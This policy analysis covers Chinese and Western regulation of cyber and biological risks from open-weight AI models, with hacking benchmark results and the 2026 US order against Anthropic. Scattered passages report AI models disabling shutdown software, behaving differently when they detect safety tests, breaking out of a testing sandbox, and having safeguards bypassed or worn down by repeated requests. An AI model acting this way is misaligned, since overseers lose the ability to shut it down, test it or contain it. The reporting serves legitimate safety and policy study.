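China officially justifies the rules as defensive. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson quoted by Insurance Journal (2025) said that they "aim to prevent the leakage and unauthorized disclosure" of information about vulnerabilities, and that they support reporting flaws directly to suppliers, including foreign ones. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, argue instead that China weaponises the flaws it collects. Dakota Cary told The Record that military and intelligence institutions take part in the databases that receive the reports. He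 said it was as if an American law made companies report flaws to the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, and then had the CIA and NSA work with CISA on the database. The two accounts are compatible, because a state can want flaws fixed at home and still exploit some of them abroad first.

It is doubtful whether these rules cover model weights. The law firm Linklaters defines a network product as hardware, software or a system that processes information as part of a network. The program that runs a model on a server clearly fits this definition, but it is less clear that the file of weights does. Even if a court decided that weights were a network product, the reporting duty would apply to defects, such as a bug that lets a stranger take over the server, and a model that writes malware on request does not have a defect of that kind.

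The rules matter more for the flaws that AI finds. In June 2026 the Chinese security company 360 unveiled Tulongfeng, a tool that searches software for vulnerabilities, and called it China's answer to Anthropic's Mythos. According to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the company claimed to have found 3,432 vulnerabilities and said the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, though Reuters could not verify the figures. Zhou Hongyi, 360's founder, called such AI a national strategic asset that could help defend infrastructure and give an offensive advantage. He feared "one-way transparency" if Americans could scan Chinese systems with Mythos while China had nothing comparable.

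If 360 tells a Chinese software company about a flaw, that company must report it to the ministry. If someone in another country finds the same flaw with a downloaded Chinese model, they can report it, sell it or use it, and the Chinese state may never learn of it. A government could therefore want to keep a model with strong hacking skills inside the country even if it cared little about victims of cybercrime elsewhere. This makes any future restriction that cites cyber risk harder to interpret, because a government could want it to protect networks, to keep an advantage in finding flaws, or both.

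### AI agents

In 2026, Chinese authorities warned most often and most specifically about AI agents, above all OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a model access to a user's files and lets it run commands. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that a national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities linked to OpenClaw between 14 and 28 April. China's computer emergency response centre and the industry ministry had already issued several warnings about it. The national computer virus centre also found many counterfeit add-ons containing Trojans, malicious programs disguised as useful ones.

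On 1 September Wang Lihong of the CAC warned that attackers who took control of agents with extensive access to a computer could use them to breach networks and steal information, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. In the same speech, Wang warned that frontier models' ability to find vulnerabilities had overturned the traditional logic of cyber defence. Wang's list of security challenges also included an accusation that unnamed countries were using misleading tests to discredit other countries' models.

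The OpenClaw warnings are about open-source software, but they are mainly meant to protect the people who install it. They advise users and companies to be careful with a powerful program, and do not propose that developers keep such programs closed. The agent guidelines of 8 May did not create new penalties either. According to Mondaq's compliance guide *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, they are a policy document, and companies that deploy agents carelessly are likely to face consequences under other laws. For example, if a customer service agent that should only look up orders can also issue refunds, the company that gave it those permissions may be liable for the losses.

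The planned standard on agents will be mandatory. It comes first in a list of 29 such standards in the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), a notice dated 27 June. The CAC is in charge, and TC260 manages the work. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting with an electronics standards institute and the computer emergency response centre. The notice allows 18 months, so the standard should be ready around the end of 2027.

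The drafters intend the standard to cover agent products and services for the public. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) lists information leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intent among the risks that prompted the plan. Regulators are supposed to use the standard as a legal basis for supervision, market access and technical testing. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law already requires network products and services to meet mandatory national standards, which gives the CAC a way to enforce the new standard.

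An agent needs software that connects the model to tools and files, so a company that uploads only weights does not supply a complete agent. The standard will probably bind whoever combines the two. However, it covers products as well as services. If the drafters count free agent software as a product, the standard could apply to software that a developer posts online but never hosts, which the Interim Measures do not clearly cover. Even if the standard did apply, requirements about permissions would make an agent safer for its owner but would not stop a criminal from giving it whatever permissions the crime requires.

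### Laboratories, pathogens and synthetic DNA

China's biological rules are strict, but they cover physical work. The Biosecurity Law took effect on 15 April 2021 and covers epidemics, biotechnology research, laboratories, genetic resources, invasive species, antimicrobial resistance, bioterrorism and biological weapons. Organisations that set up pathogen laboratories must obtain approval or register them, and individuals may not set them up. Medium- and high-risk biotechnology research also requires approval or registration, and only organisations established in mainland China may carry it out. Buyers must register purchases of listed equipment and special biological agents so that the authorities can trace them, and individuals may not own these items. Separate regulations on pathogen laboratories date from 2004.

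These controls have some value against AI-enabled biological weapons even though none of them mentions AI, because making a weapon takes more than instructions. They apply whether the instructions came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. But they do not restrict someone using a Chinese model in a country with looser laboratory rules.

Chinese law is weaker on gene synthesis. Commercial suppliers make DNA to order, so a customer could try to buy the genetic material for a dangerous virus in pieces instead of stealing a sample. Suppliers can guard against this by checking each customer and comparing each order with known dangerous sequences. The Biosecurity Law does not explicitly require this screening. Its nearest provision, on tracing listed items, is less useful if an AI design tool produces a harmful sequence that resembles nothing on a list.

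Two provisions of the Biosecurity Law might conceivably apply to an AI model. Article 61 bans biological weapons and prohibits anyone from helping others to develop, make or obtain them by any means. A developer that knowingly trained a model for a weapons programme would surely break it, but publishing a general-purpose model would be hard to call assistance. Regulators could more plausibly use Article 62, which tells ministries to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technologies that people could use for bioterrorism or biological weapons, and to supervise the listed items more closely. "Technologies" is broad enough to include a biological design model. China's export catalogue also contains pathogen items, but it regulates transfers abroad, whereas an Article 62 listing could also apply within China.

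The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines address the decision to publish more directly. Tianjin University developed these ten voluntary principles, released in 2021, with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. Under them, life scientists should weigh the harm others could do with their findings against the benefits before publishing. A laboratory about to post a capable biological model faces much the same choice. But the principles are for scientists and their institutions, carry no penalties, and set no test for AI models.

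China joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, in 1984 and has promoted the Tianjin Guidelines at its meetings. It has long demanded a binding agreement there to verify what states do in their laboratories. In November 2023, China also joined the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI summit. The signatories said they were especially concerned about the misuse of advanced AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration is good evidence that Chinese diplomats accepted the biological risk as real, but it imposed no duty on Chinese developers.

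Wang's September speech also made a more cautious claim about biology. Wang said that AI had lowered the barriers to entry in ethically risky fields such as biology and genetics, and could therefore lead to more violations of research ethics. The speech treats the problem as misconduct by scientists, as Chinese biological law mostly does, whereas the Framework warns about terrorists and weapons.

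### Is biological concern older, and does it matter?

Biological risk is the older concern in Chinese law only in some respects. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and regulated pathogen laboratories in 2004, but its criminal code has punished some computer intrusions since 1997, and the legislature passed the Cybersecurity Law about four years before it passed the Biosecurity Law in October 2020. TC260's February 2024 document on generative AI addresses both risks, mentioning malware and biological weapons together.

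Concern about cyber risk has led China to add an article on AI to a national law, adopt a policy on agents and start preparing a mandatory standard, but AI developers face nothing comparable on biological risk. This is partly because the CAC deals with networks and AI, while health, agriculture and science officials handle most biological matters, so a rule on biological misuse of models would need several agencies to cooperate. Cyber risk is also easier to observe than biological risk.

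But most of the cyber measures that concern AI protect its users. They are meant to stop agents from leaking their owners' files, or companies from running insecure software. The AI article, the agent guidelines and the planned standard were not written to stop developers from publishing models that strangers could misuse. If only AI rules with that purpose are counted, China has little more regulation of cyber risk than of biological risk.

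Even so, Webster argued in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* in July 2026 that Beijing had regulatory power it could already use against open releases, and that its failure to do so suggested officials were not worried enough to block them. The inference is reasonable but incomplete, because officials may be quite worried and still think the benefits are greater. Webster allowed for this a month later, when he predicted that officials would intervene only once risks they could not reduce in other ways outweighed the economic and reputational gains.

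He thought that a demonstration of an AI-designed pathogen, even in a laboratory, could persuade leaders to act. They might then stop the release of the most advanced models, or tell developers to remove dangerous knowledge from training data but let them keep publishing. An export rule could also affect the publication of models. Since 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry has required companies to register certain AI technologies before exporting them, although ChinaTalk finds it unclear what counts as exporting a model.

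## What tests show about cyber and biological risk from Chinese models

Before deciding whether a laboratory should publish a model's weights, a regulator needs to know what the model could help a criminal do. Chinese officials can draw on published tests from a research institute in Shanghai, the British and American governments, and a few smaller groups. These tests show that Chinese open models improved quickly at hacking up to the summer of 2026 but still trailed the best American systems. There is far less evidence on biological weapons, and the main Chinese results date from 2025.

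### Red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a scheme for judging frontier models. It is separate from TC260's similarly named Framework. Its red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines are early warnings that a model could contribute to one. A model that has crossed neither line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen the model's safeguards and control its use. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development or release until the risk comes down.

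Testers place a model in a zone by considering where people will use it, who or what might cause harm with it, and what it can do. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the scheme to 18 models in July 2025, including eight open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack.

The laboratory was less sure about biological and chemical risks. It could not rule out that most of the models were already in the yellow zone, and said it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to reach a firmer conclusion. In mid-2025, the laboratory's tests therefore gave Chinese officials more reason to worry about biology than about hacking. But the AI rules that followed mostly concerned cyber risk, so these results probably did not prompt them.

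The reassuring result on hacking soon needed updating. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the February 2026 edition of the same report, tested ten newer models. They used PACEbench, a set of 32 hacking challenges built around real software flaws:

- In 17 challenges, the model attacks a single machine with a single flaw.
- In seven, it faces several machines and usually has to work out which of them are vulnerable.
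- In five, it must break into one machine to reach the next.
- In three, a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests, protects the target.

Each model controlled an agent program with standard hacking tools. It solved a challenge if at least one of five attempts recovered a hidden piece of text, known as a flag. The overall score is a weighted average, in which the challenges with several machines and the chained attacks count for 30% each and the other two groups for 20% each. These are the scores, out of 1, of the two leading American models and five of the six Chinese ones:

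| Model | Open weights? | One machine | Several machines | Chained | Firewall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | No | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | No | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Yes | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
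| MiniMax-M2.1 | Yes | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |

The two highest-scoring Chinese models were closed, so a rule on published weights would not have applied to them. GLM-4.7, the best open Chinese model, scored half as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but slightly more than Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro. Models that could exploit a flaw on an isolated machine often got stuck investigating harmless ones when the test included several machines. None completed the longest attack chain, and those that broke into the first machine lost track of the overall goal.

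Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any of the firewalls, but their table lists one success in three for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. The overall scores add up only if those successes are counted. The text may be left over from an earlier edition, since it also names the wrong model as the weakest. The difference matters for policy because MiniMax-M2.1 is a Chinese open model. If the table is right, anyone could have downloaded a system that beat an up-to-date firewall.

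### Testing a model that others can change

Results like these describe a model as its developer released it, which is not enough for open weights. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, published a companion to the Shanghai scheme, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, that explains why. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get a model to do after retraining it. Ordinary question-and-answer tests show only the minimum a model can do, so they want testers to retrain the model for harmful tasks themselves, as the Singapore Consensus also urges.

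Few people can retrain a very large model, but attackers without that skill still matter because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the altered version for anyone to download. Tse and colleagues conclude that a capability tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one, so the thresholds for open models should be lower. They also recommend considering how well a society could withstand the harm, for instance whether its DNA suppliers screen orders.

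The document does not specify how much lower the thresholds should be, and it favours an overall judgement over a separate test for each factor. This leaves much of the decision to the developer, which has a commercial interest in the outcome. Still, a leading Chinese publisher of open models has put its name to the document, under which some models should not be released as open weights. It was published after the Commerce Ministry's October export proposal, so it cannot have informed that draft.

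### How many months behind?

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of frontier models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looks at two Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and puts the gap at four to seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

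AISI based this range on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. A data analyst might manage the easiest tasks, while the hardest call for more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

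The other tests used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this cyber range than AISI's headline figure of four to seven months suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. The headline figure fits GLM-5.2 well but overstates DeepSeek's ability to carry out a long attack. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. A model may also stall on a range because it cannot sustain a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

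The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, estimated a longer lag for the same DeepSeek model. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures had implied about two months. CAISI's estimate combines hacking with software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, so it does not directly contradict AISI's.

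CAISI's separate cyber result comes from a benchmark of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32%, against 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 32% is uncertain because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on only some of the puzzles and estimated the full score statistically.

Chinese officials have some reason to distrust CAISI, since its parent department also restricts sales of advanced chips to China. But bias is less likely because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup, and reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had found that earlier DeepSeek models lagged American models on both cost and performance, so it was willing to report an improvement.

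Open Chinese models are several months behind the best closed systems, so they add little to what those systems can already do. But unlike closed systems, they have no provider that can block hackers from using them. AISI sees this lag as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models to fix their systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. On that view, a shrinking lag makes open release riskier even if Chinese models never catch up.

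AISI also warns against projecting the gap forward. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded, and its July result does not show whether open models will soon make similar jumps.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August. They found Kimi K3 well ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the leading American models.

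The institutes first gave the models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and measured how far each model got towards turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

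Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers planted a route to the end, so a well-run company would be a much harder target.

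The institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do, but the public versions refuse many of the same requests. Kimi K3's safeguards were on during testing and did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the network. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from the public versions of the more capable American models.

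The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may come from distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. An American official had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so training on its model's answers would have improved Kimi K3's programming much more than its hacking. This explanation is plausible but untested. A shortage of computing power or specialist training data could produce the same pattern. If distillation is the cause, the gap in hacking ability depends partly on American safeguards and could close faster if Chinese developers trained their models on their own attack material.

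A later incident came closer to the loss of control that Chinese officials had been warning about. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of an AISI testing environment. It did not then attack other companies' websites, as some American models had in similar episodes, but researchers said the test showed a lack of cybersecurity controls.

### Evidence from real attacks

Tests on a cyber range can show that a model is capable of an attack, but not that anyone has used it for one. CrowdStrike found that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, which is the most direct published evidence that criminals or spies find Chinese open models useful.

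The number of countries does not measure uplift, however. Skilled hackers may have used the model to save time on attacks they would have carried out anyway. Ding and Anderson describe the finding only briefly, and do not say which version of the model the hackers used, how much of the work it did, or how many attacks succeeded. They also do not say whether the hackers ran downloaded weights or used DeepSeek's own service. If they used the service, DeepSeek could have stopped them by closing their accounts, without a ban on publishing weights.

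Price may explain some of DeepSeek's appeal. AISI estimated that a full-length run on one of its cyber ranges cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker with a list of poorly protected targets can afford many failed attempts. V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally in AISI's tests, and it complied after testers repeated the request a few times.

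By October 2026, Chinese officials therefore had stronger grounds for concern about hacking with open models than a year earlier. One Chinese open model had completed a simulated company break-in by itself, and a security company had linked another to attacks around the world. But both findings came from foreign organisations, and the CAC's Wang Lihong had complained in September that other countries were using misleading tests to discredit rival models.

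### The biological evidence is much thinner

There is no comparable evidence on biological risk. None of the British and American tests of Chinese models in 2026 measured whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon, and AISI says its cyber results cannot support conclusions about other abilities. No published investigation has linked a Chinese model to a biological attack.

The most relevant Chinese results are still those that Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. It tested whether models could find and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures, what they knew about hazardous biology and chemistry, and whether they refused inappropriate requests for that knowledge. The finding that most models might be in the yellow zone means that their scores were too high for the laboratory to declare them safe, not that anyone showed them to be dangerous.

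The laboratory's biological results were also 15 months old by the time of the October 2026 export proposal. They cover models such as DeepSeek-R1, but not GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro or Kimi K3. For the February 2026 edition, the laboratory retested hacking, persuasion, deception and other risks, but not biology.

General science tests give indirect evidence about biological risk. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad and doctoral-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% in CAISI's testing and Opus 4.6 scored 72%. On another hard science test, they scored 90% and 91% respectively. DeepSeek's model was much further behind Opus 4.6 on hacking, so Chinese models may not lag by the same number of months in biology as in cyber. But solving exam problems is very different from growing a virus, and these scores don't measure what the model would agree to explain.

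*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which describes a platform that tracks frontier models, reports that the highest biological risk index among them rose by 38% in a year, compared with 31% for cyber offence. These increases are a reason to look more closely, but they do not measure how much the models would help a novice in a laboratory.

The published tests neither confirm nor rule out the danger from Chinese open models, so it is hard to say what official warnings about biology are based on. Officials may have classified results, or they may just accept the general argument that a capable model makes expertise easier to obtain.

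### Tests that nobody publishes

Outsiders see only part of the testing done in China. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.AI) and rated nine of them medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that CAICT anonymised most of its reported results. Readers therefore cannot usually tell which models did badly, but CAICT knows and could tell the ministry.

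A developer that publishes no safety results may therefore still have tested its models, or someone else may have. It might keep the results private because they would embarrass it or show attackers what to ask for, and publishing biology results might even be illegal. It might also have run no tests. Counting published reports is a fair way to judge how open companies are with the public, but it reveals little about how much they or their regulators know.

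Independent Chinese testers have begun to supply some of the missing information. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without funding or special access from DeepSeek. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the testers told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun tested how the model behaves as an agent, not whether it could help with hacking or weapons.

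Fangcun also noticed that the model often seemed to recognise when it was being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found the same in several Chinese models, including an earlier Kimi model. Some of these models behaved differently when they recognised a test. A misleading test matters more for an open model, because its developer cannot recall the weights after discovering the mistake.

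## How Western governments and laboratories treat the same risks

A model's hacking score affects its release only if someone has set a limit beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the strongest models in these tests, have published such limits since 2023. Shanghai AI Laboratory followed with its coloured zones in 2025, and Z.AI with its framework for open weights in November 2026. It is fairer to compare laboratories with laboratories and governments with governments than to compare a Chinese regulation with an American company's promise, as people often do, because a government can be more or less worried than its companies.

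### Laboratory thresholds

In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company explains how it meets a Californian law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for the largest models. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or US$1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI grades what a model can do in three tiers, which run roughly as follows for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons:

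| Tier | Hacking | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives about as much help as public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Adds little to what a search engine offers, or gives experts minor help |
| 2 | Lets a small organisation automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Lets a novice with a basic technical background create a known threat |
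| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one with laboratory equipment and no human help |

Kimi K3 completed its attack on a weakly defended practice network once in ten attempts. It would probably fall short of tier 2 for hacking, although the definitions leave a lot to judgement.

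OpenAI can still release a model that reaches a higher tier, unless it estimates that the risk remaining after safeguards is too high. It could therefore approve a tier 2 model as a monitored service but refuse to publish the weights. OpenAI takes its distribution plans into account, but the tiers are the same for open and closed models.

For tier 2 in the weapons column, OpenAI uses an unusual baseline. It asks how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Using a fixed baseline captures the combined effect of successive models, which a test of marginal risk can miss.

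OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a risk threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. It did so for biology in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stronger blocking of dangerous requests and better protection of the weights against theft for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Shanghai AI Laboratory, equally unsure about biology that summer, called for more assessment instead.

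The two American companies therefore reached their biological thresholds early. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no equivalent threshold for hacking, but by June 2026 its precautions centred on hacking. When it launched Fable 5, a model for the general public, it added safeguards that many users found too broad, and it kept customer data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) concedes that someone will probably find a general way past the safeguards eventually. The company relies on noticing and shutting down such attempts quickly, which works only for a closed model.

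The closest Western parallel to a Chinese open release is OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before publishing the weights, the company retrained the larger model for biological and hacking tasks to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. It released the models after concluding that the retrained version stayed below its risk thresholds. Z.AI endorsed much the same method 15 months later. Leading laboratories in both countries therefore accept, at least on paper, that developers should test how dangerous deliberate retraining could make a model before they publish its weights.

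### Europe's duties for the largest models

The EU has the most developed binding rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail and lists the same four risks that OpenAI addresses: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

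The Act exempts developers of open models from some of the documentation that other developers must supply to regulators and customers, unless the model poses systemic risk. The developer of a very large open model therefore has the same safety duties as the developer of a closed one. The Act also applies to foreign developers that put a model on the European market, so a Chinese laboratory that publishes weights could have duties in Europe that China's generative AI rules do not impose at home.

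Whether this would stop a dangerous release is less certain. The computing power that went into a model is a crude guide to how well it can hack. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but someone has to notice the danger first. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it cannot recall published weights. The developer of those weights will hear about most incidents from others, if at all.

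China has no comparable duty for frontier models, because the registration threshold in TC260's first Framework was only advisory. The two governments therefore differ in what they require, regardless of which lists more risks.

### Washington and open weights

American policy has been much less steady. In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. American export law generally does not cover information that is freely available, so a company could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the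 administration adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule.

Two months later, the new administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open models, partly so that other countries would build on American technology. The US government thus saw the same commercial and diplomatic value in openness as the Chinese government did, but the most popular open models were increasingly Chinese.

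The concern grew in June 2026, when Z.AI released GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* describes officials and lawmakers who feared that China could use powerful AI for surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions. But American companies liked the low prices of Chinese models, and Microsoft was reportedly considering a version of DeepSeek hosted in the United States. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities in a White House memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

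These complaints have different remedies. American laboratories can guard their systems better against theft, and the government can reduce dependence on a rival's technology by keeping Chinese models out of sensitive offices. Neither step would hinder a criminal who downloads a Chinese model from a server in a third country. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of Chinese AI, but even a complete American ban of this kind would mostly constrain people who obey American law.

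American officials have concentrated on slowing China and staying ahead. On 20 November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. These limits may delay the next Chinese model but do not address models already published.

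### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The American government took its most drastic action on AI-enabled hacking against an American company with closed models. Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials that spring with its ability to find and exploit software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order under which companies would voluntarily give the government 30 days to test frontier models for dangerous hacking ability before their public release.

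Anthropic then released Fable 5, reportedly a safer relative of Mythos. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours tight controls on China, says the company did not submit Fable to the testing period. Anthropic says the American government, the UK's AISI and others helped it test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. Both accounts could be true if this testing took place outside the new scheme.

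On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, that required a licence before any foreign person could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement also applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

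According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had bypassed the safeguards and gained access to the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

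Outsiders could not settle the argument, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down and the government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to the lack of a clear legal process. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new frontier models.

The legal basis was doubtful. The letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it barred all foreigners, including citizens of American allies. It also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. An Anthropic customer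 with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The restriction lasted 18 days, and the government lifted it in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic said that the approved organisations operated and defended critical infrastructure. On 30 June the Commerce Department ended the restriction altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

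The episode shows how quickly a government can act against a closed model. A letter to Anthropic cut off every user within hours, and a second letter restored access for chosen defenders. Neither would have achieved much if Anthropic had published the weights. Even a ban on further transfers might have failed because of the exclusion for published information. The order also set an example for Beijing. A week after it ended, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were weighing export controls on the country's own models.

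### Whose hackers?

Western and Chinese authorities describe the same techniques, but they often have different attackers in mind. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment presents China as a persistent cyber threat to the American government, companies and infrastructure. The law that Washington chose in June named Chinese and Russian military intelligence. China's Framework warns of criminals and extremists, while the country's state security minister pointed to American systems. Officials on either side who warn about AI-enabled hacking may be less concerned with keeping a tool from criminals than with which country has the better one.

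OpenAI's list and the EU code share four categories of risk, whereas the Chinese Framework also includes ideology, jobs and foreign supply. Overlapping categories don't always cover the same risks. OpenAI's concern about manipulation extends to election interference, while Chinese regulators apply similar language to opinions that the Communist Party dislikes.

The public evidence on these risks is better in the West. UK AISI and CAISI publish scores for named models, whereas CAICT in China mostly withholds the names. However, the June order shows that the United States can be as secretive about its decisions as China is about its tests.

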